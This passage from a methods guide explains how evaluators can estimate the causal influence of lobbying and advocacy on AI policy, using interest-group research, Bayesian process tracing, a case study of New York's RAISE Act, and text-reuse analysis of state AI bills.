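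The same problem arises when dividing credit between inside work and outside pressure. If a company's safety staff and its critics nearly always want the same thing, we may not be able to tell which of them influenced the company, even from a large set of cases. The most useful cases are those in which they wanted different things.

The results on interest groups have held up better, but all three sets of preferences together explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Bashir also found that when neither the affluent nor people on middle incomes favoured a change, it still happened 23% of the time.

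The two large studies seem to disagree about interest groups, since Gilens and Page found that the groups' positions mattered and Baumgartner and colleagues found that their resources barely did. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that both can be true because the positions of a few entrenched groups matter, while the total spending on each side cancels out. That may be part of the explanation, but Baumgartner and colleagues also found that having more of the most renowned lobbies didn't help a side win, and in 17 of their issues those lobbies were fighting one another. Gilens and Page subtracted opponents from supporters, so their measure picks out the cases where powerful groups mostly agreed. Agreement among powerful groups may matter more than the power of any one of them.

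### Why blocking is easier than passing

A bill usually has to get through several stages, and its opponents need to stop it at only one. If a bill has an 80% chance of passing each of five stages, its chance of passing them all is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Many proposals fail for lack of attention before anyone has to oppose them. Those who want change also disagree about what it should be. Baumgartner and colleagues found rival camps of reformers working against each other on 22 of the 98 issues, whereas defenders of existing policy almost always united.

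Even broad support doesn't remove this bias. When interest groups and affluent Americans both strongly favoured a proposal, Gilens and Page estimated its chance of adoption at only about 56%.

Groups that block bills generally deserve less credit than groups that pass them. In the 98-issue study, defenders in a weak position relative to their opponents had a 76% chance of keeping the existing policy for two years, and those in a strong position had a 94% chance. So most of the bills that the strong defenders "defeated" would have failed anyway.

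Groups also tend to fight hardest when they expect to lose, which can make them look ineffective. Imagine a trade association that opposes twenty bills. Ten have little support, and nine of them fail after the association makes a few phone calls. The other ten are popular, and only three would fail without any lobbying. The association runs an expensive campaign against these ten, and five fail. A researcher who compared the two sets of bills would think that lobbying backfires, because fewer bills failed where the association lobbied hard, even though the campaign defeated two that would otherwise have passed.

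Dür (2008) notes in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a group can look ineffective because its lobbying went into countering a rival's. A group can also look more influential than it is, since groups often choose the fights they expect to win.

### Three ways of measuring influence

Dür sorts the methods researchers use into process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment. Process tracing tests explanations of a single case against evidence of the steps that led to the result. It tends to miss influence because private meetings leave gaps in the record.

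Researchers who measure attributed influence ask interest groups, their rivals or outside experts who they think was influential. The method is cheap, and the answers can cover every route to influence, including private contacts, public campaigns and help in getting friendly officials elected. But the answers reflect reputation. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür reports that on European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain that they are weak and the other side is powerful. Experts may repeat what they have read, or the common belief that big companies are powerful. Researchers also tend not to ask what a group changed.

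Preference attainment is the match between what a group asked for and what the government decided. Vannoni writes in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that the field had recently converged on this measure. Researchers can apply it to many cases at once and use it to detect influence that nobody saw, such as influence through a secret meeting or a minister's unspoken fear that companies will invest elsewhere. It can also wrongly credit a group that was lucky or that agreed with people who had influence.

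Whether lobbying looks successful can depend on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose an AI law's strictness is scored from 0 (no law) to 100. A safety group wants 80, a company wants 20, and the law comes out at 50. Each is 30 points from what it wanted, so by simple distance they did equally well. But without a deal there would have been no law, and compared with that outcome the safety group is 50 points closer to its goal and the company is 10 points further from its own. Now suppose the law would have come out at 70 if the company hadn't lobbied. The company then moved it by 20 points, although it ended up worse off than with no law. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) confirms that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers account for the policy that would apply without a deal. The outcome without the company's lobbying, 70 in this example, is harder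 to establish because nobody observes it.

*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) argues that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in EU lawmaking, though it can protect its interests where there is little conflict between groups. This finding calls for caution because business could lose more often and still have had more influence, if the laws would have been much stricter without its lobbying.

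Groups' preferences are also hard to establish. A group may ask for more than it wants so that it has something to give up. Some issues also matter more to a group than others. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on only 20% of issues but should count as quite influential because it succeeds on all the ones it cares about.

Dür suggests combining methods because process tracing is likely to underestimate influence and preference attainment is likely to overestimate it. An evaluator could treat the two estimates as rough lower and upper limits.

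### What people send to regulators about AI

Studies of AI lobbying so far mostly describe what groups asked for or submitted. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation, held a year before it proposed the AI Act. Businesses were less worried about AI than other groups and wanted laxer rules, especially in countries with strong AI industries. But every type of group supported regulation with some mandatory requirements. Nearly all of the groups could therefore say they had asked for the binding rules that the EU went on to propose, and only the details of those rules could show whose view prevailed.

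Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied public comments sent to American federal agencies, which usually have to invite and consider such comments when they plan a rule. The researchers gathered comments from 40 dockets (agencies' public files on a proposed rule or a request for information) that concerned AI and had led to some official response. They removed comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

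For comments of the same length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society organisations cited every kind of source more often than businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. The trade associations that often represent them cited legal sources at more than three times their rate, which Tran and colleagues think may reflect a division of labour. Commenters of all types often cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

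Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow AI companies to overwhelm regulators with technical information, which is a common worry. Companies have other routes, including private lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. The study also provides little evidence about outside pressure, because the mass letters that might have shown it were among the comments removed.

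Evidence supplied by a group influences a rule only if the agency reads it, believes it and, because of it, makes a change that it would not otherwise have made. Tran and colleagues could not test any of these steps, partly because many of the dockets have not yet produced a regulation. Even a citation by the agency is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly ones from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that will stand up in court, so a cited comment may have served mainly to help the agency defend its rule.

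Other research on comments is mixed. Tran and colleagues report that early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence on rules, while later work by Yackee and others found that it did. Studies that use computers to compare large numbers of comments with the final rules find weak links at best. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The survey measures attributed influence, and officials have reason to prefer that answer to saying that they gave way to pressure. Matching texts has similar limits. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) treats a match between a lobby's papers and a politician's speeches as a sign of shared views, which may or may not come from influence.

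### A starting range, and why AI may differ

These figures can give a rough estimate of how often an effort caused the change that followed it. As in the earlier example of Anthropic's delay, the estimate is the rise in the chance of change divided by the chance of change with the effort.

| Difference between the cases | Lower chance of change | Higher chance of change | Share due to the difference |
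|---|---|---|---|
| Reformers strong rather than weak relative to opponents (two years) | 17% | 32% | 47% |
| Powerful groups strongly in favour rather than neutral (four years) | about 30% | 47% | about 36% |
| White House pushing for change (two years) | 12% | 71% | 83% |

The shares are calculated as if correlations were effects. They are too high if groups join causes that are already winning, and too low if strong campaigns provoke strong opposition. The 47% also falls to almost zero over four years.

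For a law or regulation, a defensible starting estimate is a 10% to 40% chance that the change would not have happened when it did without the combined effort of everyone outside government on the winning side. The estimate for a single organisation should start lower, at perhaps 2% to 10%, because each side in the 98-issue study averaged about ten major participants. For a claim to have blocked a bill, 5% to 20% seems reasonable. The same method, applied to the defenders' 76% and 94%, gives a share of 19%. These ranges are judgments, and good evidence about the case should change them substantially. The research gives no reason to start with a higher estimate for inside work than for outside pressure, since De Bruycker and Beyers found neither inherently more successful.

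The evaluator has several reasons to adjust the range for AI. The large American studies cover only the federal government, from 1981 to the early 2000s. In most of the 98 issues, lobbying had begun before the study and continued after it, often over well-established policies. AI has fewer settled rules, so the bias toward existing policy may be weaker. Officials may also depend more on outsiders for technical knowledge, which would raise the estimate for inside work. But incidents and sudden advances in AI can change officials' minds without any campaign, which would lower the estimates for both inside work and outside pressure. Where the president acts by executive order, as Biden and Trump have on AI, the evaluator should first ask what the White House already wanted, and then consider whether any lobby had an effect.

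The research applies least well to company decisions. A chief executive can adopt a safety policy without a committee vote, so one persuasive colleague or one frightening headline might be enough. But the company might have adopted the policy anyway for commercial reasons, and nobody has a random sample of the requests that AI companies turned down. For a change in company practice, it seems better to start with a range as wide as 5% to 50% and rely more on the evidence from the case.

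## Testing rival explanations of a single case

The starting range comes from other cases. To narrow it, an evaluator has to find out how this particular decision came about. The method for doing so is process tracing. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, compares it to detective work, in which the investigator reasons forward from the suspects and backward from the crime. The procedure is simple to state:

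1. List the rival explanations, including ones that no campaigner would offer.
2. For each explanation, write down who should have told whom what, and when, at every step up to the decision.
3. Look for evidence on which the explanations disagree.
4. Raise or lower the estimate for each explanation according to how well it predicted what turned up.

### Listing the rivals and their predictions

Bennett suggests looking for explanations in the group's own account of how its work was supposed to succeed, accounts by other participants and by reporters, general theories from social science, and a standard list of outside causes such as elections and economic cycles. Leaving out a plausible explanation distorts the estimates for all the others. A common mistake is to investigate the favoured explanation in depth and its rivals only briefly.

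The rival explanations also need to be concrete. Testing "the campaign caused the change" against "the campaign didn't cause the change" works poorly, because the second covers many different explanations. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker if the other possibility is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

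The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* recommends setting out each step from the supposed cause to the outcome, and the evidence that step should have left. Suppose a policy group says that its briefing led a minister to add a testing requirement to an AI bill. On this account, the group briefed an adviser, who raised the idea with the minister, who asked officials for a draft. Those steps should have left a calendar entry, a note to the minister, an instruction to officials and a dated draft. If a draft from before the briefing already contained the requirement, the claim fails.

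Bennett advises starting the chain when people first learned what was coming, even if they learned it through a leak or a rumour. A company may change its plans when a reporter first calls, weeks before the article appears.

### Four tests

Suppose an AI company publishes its first safety framework a month after a newspaper exposé. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The exposé may have forced the company to publish, or its safety team may have been about to publish anyway. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts the tests that evidence can provide into four types, by whether an explanation needs to pass the test and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

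A **straw in the wind** is evidence that slightly favours one explanation. For example, the company might say in its announcement that it wants to earn back public trust. It is a little more likely to say this if the exposé forced it to act, but companies often write that way.

A **hoop test** is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. If the exposé was the cause, the company must have decided to publish after learning that the exposé was coming. Minutes showing that the board approved the framework before the reporter's first call would rule out the exposé as the cause. Minutes showing a later approval would be consistent with the explanation but do little to confirm it, because the safety team may just have been slow.

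A **smoking gun** is evidence that strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence barely weakens that explanation. An example would be a message from the chief executive telling staff to publish something before the next article appears. Executives seldom put such instructions in writing, and outsiders rarely see the ones that exist.

A **doubly decisive** test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A complete drafting history might confirm the exposé explanation, by showing that a team started the framework only after the reporter called and wrote it in a week, or the rival explanation, by showing that a finished draft was already waiting for its release date. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, though several weaker tests together may achieve the same result.

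The table uses invented probabilities to show how the tests differ. Its last two columns give the chance that the exposé was the cause, assuming that chance was 50% before the test.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the exposé was the cause | Chance if the safety team was the cause | Estimate if found | Estimate if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
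| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 0.5% | 98% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |

The labels are only a rough guide, because the strength of a test depends on what the investigator already believes. In Collier's example, from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", one suspect in a savage killing is a timid man. An investigator who thinks a timid man could never have struck such a blow will treat his timidity as a failed hoop test and rule him out, while one who thinks it merely unlikely will treat it as a straw in the wind.

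Fairfield and Charman would drop labels such as "smoking gun" because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They cite a published example of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a 20% chance of appearing if the explanation was true and a 5% chance if it was false. That ratio of four to one would raise someone's confidence in the explanation from 50% to only 80%. It seems best to use the labels to decide what evidence to look for, then use the ratios to judge how strongly it supports an explanation.

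### Bayes' rule

The estimates in the table come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

or, for explanations A and B and a piece of evidence E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

Here P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence if A is true, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. To estimate it, the evaluator has to assume A is true and judge how surprising the evidence would be, then do the same for B. Evidence that fits an explanation can still count against it if the evidence fits a rival better.

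Fairfield and Charman examine why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted a 2005 tax reform that ended a subsidy mostly helping the rich. Fairfield's explanation is outside pressure. The opposition's presidential candidate had been blaming the government for inequality, and the president publicly challenged the opposition to prove its concern by supporting the reform. One rival explanation is that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005, because fewer of their assets qualified for the subsidy.

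Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered ending the subsidy in several earlier reforms but had given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judge this evidence about 1,000 times as probable if the president's challenge was the cause as if the institutions were, because the institutions had not changed since those reforms. But they judge it only about twice as probable if the president's challenge was the cause as if the supporters' shrinking stake was.

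The former president and a finance official also credited the challenge. Fairfield and Charman judge these statements ten times as probable under their own explanation as under either rival. They did not set the ratio higher because both men would have had some reason to tell that story even if it was false. The combined evidence favors the challenge by about 10,000 to 1 over the institutions and 20 to 1 over the shrinking stake. Someone who first thought the shrinking stake twenty times as likely as the challenge would end up undecided between them.

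### What happened to the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a good case to practise on, because journalists reported on several versions of it. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. By then, amendments had removed outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

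A New York governor can agree to sign a bill in return for a second bill that changes it, an arrangement called chapter amendments. On December 9, Governor Kathy Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its entire text crossed out and replaced. Lapowsky first reported, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that the replacement was taken nearly verbatim from SB 53, which California had enacted earlier that year. After negotiations with the sponsors, Hochul signed the act on December 19, a day before her deadline, and by the end of March 2026 she had also signed the amending bill, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

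| | Bill passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Signed compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
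| Models trained to imitate larger ones | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

At least three outcomes need explaining: that there is a law, that Hochul rewrote it, and that parts of the original came back.

There is a good case that the sponsors caused New York to have a law at all. Without the legislature's vote in June, Hochul would have had nothing to sign in December. She reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused the rewrite, so their willingness to bargain mattered too. But having a law may not matter much by itself. The largest developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, and copying it would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations as well. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the proposed text and vetoing the bill.

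The sponsors are also the best explanation for the restored provisions. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* reports that Hochul's office had treated its text as a best offer, which the sponsors initially could not accept. Ten days later the 72-hour deadline was back, and companies had to report incidents they reasonably believed had happened, as well as confirmed ones. Safety plans had to describe in "detail" how a company would handle risks. The compromise also created an oversight office with powers that go beyond California's law.

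There are two other explanations to rule out. Hochul may have asked for more than she wanted so that she could give some of it up, or the industry may not have minded the parts that returned. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the local technology industry's lobbying group, preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. If that wording came back, the sponsors won something the industry didn't oppose. Tech:NYC's marked-up copy of the bill would help show whether it did. The parts that stayed out, especially the ban on releasing unsafe models, would probably have constrained companies more than a shorter deadline does. But companies would hardly have asked for higher fines for repeat violations or for the fees that pay for the new office.

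Credit for the office also depends on what it does, and it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

### Why Hochul rewrote the bill

The rewrite is the hardest of the three outcomes to explain. Hochul may have given in to industry pressure, or she may have wanted New York's rules to match California's.

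The most dramatic evidence for industry pressure is an advertisement from Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group began attacking Bores, who was running for Congress, and the RAISE Act in the same week that Hochul sent back the bill. The primary was more than six months away, so Lapowsky suggests that the group may also have been trying to influence Hochul. A source who had seen the rewrite had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul.

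Spending on the advertisement was fairly small. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) puts it at nearly $120,000, from a group that had pledged $100 million. It is also unclear whether the advertisement first ran before or after Hochul sent back the bill. If it first ran afterwards, it could have influenced her only if her office knew it was coming.

She received money from both sides. LittleSis, a watchdog group, counts technology companies in the AI business among her top donor groups, and a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 during 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. Bores, who wanted her to sign the bill, held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign, about twice the cost of the advertisement. The donations show that both camps thought her decision was worth paying for, but they give little evidence of why she made it.

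Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations have no impact on government decisions. Fairfield and Charman advise treating such a statement as "this person said this" and asking how likely the person was to say it under each explanation. A spokesperson would almost certainly deny that donations mattered whether or not they did, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the denial should not change the estimate.

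According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's text went beyond what Tech:NYC had sought, which would be odd if she was simply giving the lobby what it wanted. But the sources disliked her proposal and may have wanted to make it look extreme. Tech:NYC was also only one part of the industry, and Leading the Future opposed state rules like the RAISE Act altogether. When Hochul signed, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and welcomed the alignment with California.

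The copying fits a governor who wanted uniform rules, and Hochul's statement praised a "unified benchmark" for the two states. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies had themselves been urging changes that would bring the bill closer to SB 53, so the copying is weaker evidence of her motive than it looks.

The numbers below are illustrative. They start with a 60% chance that industry pressure was the cause and a 40% chance that it was a wish for uniform rules. The 60% is above the 10% to 40% starting range for laws because the exercise allows only these two explanations.

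| Evidence | Probability under industry pressure | Probability under a wish for uniform rules | Likelihood ratio | Chance of industry pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the text came from SB 53 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 46% |
| The text went beyond Tech:NYC's request | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 34% |
| The advertisement ran that week | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 44% |

A governor under pressure could have vetoed the bill or cut a few clauses, so the wholesale copying is more probable if she wanted uniformity. The advertisement's ratio is modest because the super PAC had good reason to advertise just before her deadline even if she paid no attention. Altogether,

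(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.4 / 0.7) × (0.3 / 0.5) × (0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.77,

and odds of 0.77 to 1 are a probability of 0.77 / 1.77, or about 0.44. Industry pressure has gone from the favourite to slightly behind.

Suppose another evaluator finds the advertisement's timing more suspicious, and gives it a probability of 0.9 under industry pressure and 0.3 under a wish for uniform rules. If nothing else changes, the odds become 1.54 to 1, and the chance of industry pressure rises to about 0.61. The two evaluators would then favor different explanations because they weighed the timing of one advertisement differently.

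The starting estimate matters about as much. With the original likelihoods, someone who starts at 50% ends at 34%, and someone who starts at 80% ends at 67%. An honest analyst would give the range and say that this evidence cannot separate the two explanations. Fairfield and Charman warn that when the evidence is mixed, small changes in arbitrary numbers can swing the result. They also found that a full analysis of one case ran longer than the original article, which covered four cases. They think the numbers are more useful for finding out where people disagree. In this example the disagreement is about the advertisement, so the next step is to find out when Hochul's office first heard of it.

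The list of explanations was also too short. In the same week, President Trump said he would sign an executive order against state AI laws. Some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard, so Hochul may have thought a copy of it was more likely to survive. Suppose this third explanation, the federal threat, starts at 20% and the other two share the remaining 80% in the same proportions as before. If the evidence is as likely under it as under the wish for uniform rules, the chance of industry pressure falls from 44% to 32% without any new evidence. The wish for uniform rules is then at 42% and the federal threat at 26%.

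### Explanations that overlap

This form of Bayes' rule requires mutually exclusive explanations, but the two main explanations here could both be true. Technology lobbyists won changes to the bill by arguing that companies needed uniform state rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. Hochul may have wanted uniform rules because a lobbyist persuaded her. The "industry pressure" explanation also combines the lobbyists' inside work with the super PAC's outside pressure.

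Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, recommend rewording the explanations so that no two can be true together, even if they share some causes. In their example of protests against dictators, two possible causes are a stolen election and opposition from religious or nationalist leaders. One explanation is that the stolen election is the central cause, and another is that the leaders' opposition is. A third is that protests are unlikely unless both are present, and a fourth is that each independently makes protests more likely. "Both matter" is unsuitable because it is too vague to predict anything.

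For the RAISE Act, four exclusive explanations might be:

| Explanation of the rewrite | What Hochul's office should have been drafting |
|---|---|
| Outside pressure | Something close to the June bill until the super PAC threatened Bores in November, then the California text |
| Inside work | Something close to the June bill until lobbyists made the case for uniform rules, then the California text |
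| Both, with each needed | A mild rewrite after the lobbyists' meetings, and a complete one only after the super PAC's threat |
| Neither | The California text from soon after California acted, before the lobbying and the threat |

Dated drafts from the autumn of 2025 would come close to being doubly decisive, meaning that they would confirm one explanation and rule out the others. The advertisement, the donations and the denial attracted more attention but are much weaker evidence. Writing out the table before collecting evidence makes it easier to see which documents are worth requesting.

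Sometimes two explanations predict the same documents. If the super PAC's threat and the lobbyists' meetings had come in the same week, the evaluator could not use the drafts to distinguish outside pressure from inside work, and would have to report the two together.

### Evidence that is not independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one accounts for the evidence already used. The calculation above broke this rule. Once we know that Hochul copied SB 53, and that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording, it follows that her text went beyond what the group wanted. The second piece of evidence therefore largely repeats the first. Setting its ratio to 1 raises the probability of industry pressure from 44% to 56%, so double counting alone changed which explanation came out as most likely.

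News reports can also repeat one another. Lapowsky relied on two people who had seen the rewrite. Axios also relied on people who had seen it, and credited Lapowsky's outlet, Transformer, with reporting the story first. The two reports may have used the same sources. Five independent clues with a ratio of 1.5 each would combine to about 7.6 to 1, which is respectable evidence, but five reports of the same clue would still have a combined ratio of only 1.5.

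The remedy is to group evidence by where it came from before giving it numbers. Fairfield and Charman treated the Chilean president's and the finance official's statements as a single piece of evidence because the two had presumably discussed what happened. For the same reason, a researcher will usually learn less from a tenth interview with a legislator's staff than from a first interview with the governor's.

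### Missing evidence

Nobody has published a memo in which Hochul's staff discuss their fear of the super PAC. Whether that matters depends on how likely we'd be to see one if the super PAC did frighten them. Suppose there was a 20% chance that someone wrote about that fear and a 10% chance that the document would have leaked by now. We'd then expect to see it only 2% of the time, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.98 and we can ignore it.

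Other gaps are more informative. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* repeats the example of feeling in a pocket for change, where finding no coins in reach means there are almost certainly none. New York's lobbying disclosures are somewhat similar. When Hochul vetoed a different AI bill in November 2026, Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, could name Netflix and the Motion Picture Association among those who had lobbied her on it because the state's records listed them. If a company claims to have lobbied her on the RAISE Act but does not appear in the records for 2025, its claim is doubtful.

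The evaluator should estimate the chance of finding each document before searching for it, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that a missing document never mattered.

### Stories fitted after the fact

Bores lost the congressional primary in June 2026, after the super PAC had made him its main target. Neither a loss nor a win would have been good evidence of what Hochul believed six months earlier. Even if the loss showed that she had been right to fear the group, it would not show that she did fear it. It is also unclear what the loss shows about the super PAC's power. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand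 votes of winning.

People can also revise an explanation to avoid being wrong. Suppose the advertisement turns out to have first run on December 11, two days after Hochul sent back the bill. Someone who had blamed the advertisement could now blame the threat of advertisements. That is quite plausible, since The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, was already responding on November 17 to news that the super PAC would target Bores. But the new explanation fits the December 11 date only because it was revised to do so.

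An evaluator can revise an explanation in the middle of a case, provided they then test it against evidence that did not prompt the revision. Bennett compares this to a doctor who suspects a rare illness because of an unexpected test result and orders another test for the same patient, rather than looking for a different patient. TASO adds that the bigger the revision, the more important it is to find and test new predictions. If the November threat was what frightened Hochul, her office's position should have hardened between mid-November and December 9, and the sponsors' staff would probably know whether it did.

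Hochul's later decisions offer another, weaker check. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in September 2026 she followed California again by suggesting that New York might require a way to shut AI systems down. We'd expect that from a governor who likes to match California, but not from one who is afraid of the industry. Two months later, she vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers. Trade groups had told her the bill might be unconstitutional, and she gave much the same reason for her veto. We'd expect that if the industry had influenced her, but also if the bill really did have a constitutional problem.

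## Tracing wording from advocates and companies into laws and policies

The text of New York's rewritten RAISE Act is easy to trace to California's SB 53 by comparing the two. Most borrowing is harder to spot, because a clause may have passed through several states or a company may have marked its draft confidential. Text-reuse analysis looks for wording in a law or policy that also appears in an earlier document. It can provide strong evidence of where the words came from, but much weaker evidence of why they became law.

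### How to match texts

John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp brought the method to the study of Congress in 2015, when they traced parts of the 2010 Affordable Care Act back to earlier bills. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings state legislators and companies together and circulates model bills for the legislators to adapt. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) cites his work as evidence that such organisations are crucial to understanding how state policies spread.

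The usual steps are:

1. Collect the model text, any lobbying papers and every version of the bill, with dates.
2. Split them into sentences and drop the very short ones.
3. Score how similar each sentence in one document is to each sentence in the other.
4. Choose the score that counts as a match, and the number of matches that makes two documents similar.
5. Remove boilerplate, such as standard penalty clauses and definitions from existing law.
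6. Put the matching passages in order of date.
7. Read them.

For example, suppose a model bill contains the sentence "A developer shall publish a summary of its safety tests within 30 days of releasing a model." A simple score counts the words that someone would have to delete and insert to turn it into the sentence in the bill:

score = 1 − (deletions + insertions) / (total words in both sentences)

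| Sentence in the bill | Deletions and insertions | Total words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer shall publish a summary of its safety tests within 90 days of releasing a covered model. | 3 | 35 | 91% |
| A developer may publish a summary of its safety tests within 30 days of releasing a model. | 2 | 34 | 94% |
| Companies must make a summary of their test results public no later than a month after launch. | 26 | 34 | 24% |

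With a threshold of 80%, the first two sentences count as copies and the third doesn't. The last step matters because the third would have nearly the same effect as the model, while the second, which has the highest score, turns a duty into an option. A reader can also look for copied mistakes, such as a reference to a section that the new bill doesn't have. These are better evidence than copied good drafting, because nobody would arrive at them independently.

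Software that compares meaning could catch the third sentence, though someone would still have to read the matches. Suresh and colleagues used such a program on speeches and amendments in the European Parliament.

Boilerplate is hard to distinguish from lobbying because wording that lobbyists supply can become boilerplate. *How Do Regulations and Technology Affect Service Allocation and Market Structure?* (2024) notes that 41% of the American states that regulate what private insurers pay for telemedicine used the same phrase, a sign of common drafting sources. A trade association had circulated model wording for these laws, and the National Conference of State Legislatures later offered lawmakers a toolkit of standard phrasings. Legislators can use a phrase from a toolkit without ever meeting the group that wrote it.

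### Three model bills and 1,804 AI bills

The largest search for copied text in AI legislation is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University released in January 2026. It compares 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills. One model bill reportedly came from Workday, which sells software for managing staff. The others came from ALEC and from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group.

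They used sentences of at least 10 words and counted a score of 80% or more as a match. The score counts characters rather than words and compares each model sentence with the best-fitting stretch of the bill, so it still detects a clause copied into a longer sentence. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least 10 of the model's sentences matched.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total |
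|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

That is at most 25 introduced bills, or about 1.4% of the sample, and most introduced bills never become law. The true share of bills with borrowed text is probably higher, since many other groups write model legislation. CWA's *Model legislation on AI in the workplace* (2026), for instance, comes from a trade union. The totals for the three model bills are also not quite comparable, because the Lawyers' Committee bill is longer than the other two and a bill can reach the ten-sentence threshold by copying a smaller share of it.

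The dates are a bigger problem. Workday's text became public only in March 2024, yet three of the matching bills are from 2023. Pham and colleagues say they can't tell whether Workday showed the text to legislators privately or based it on those bills. The same question arises for the other two model bills, because the Lawyers' Committee released its bill in December 2023 and ALEC finished its own in August 2024, after many legislatures had ended their sessions for the year.

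The researchers also used only the latest version of each bill, but sorted the bills by introduction date. A 2023 bill could therefore have gained the matching words in a 2024 amendment. To find out who copied whom, an evaluator needs to know when the words first appeared in each document.

### How much the threshold matters

Journalists had already looked for Workday's text by reading. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, published in March 2024, reported close resemblances in bills from six states: California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Pham and colleagues' method found a seventh, Oklahoma, but Connecticut's bill fell below their threshold. (Their own article about the study, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, mentions the extra state and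 leaves out the missing one.)

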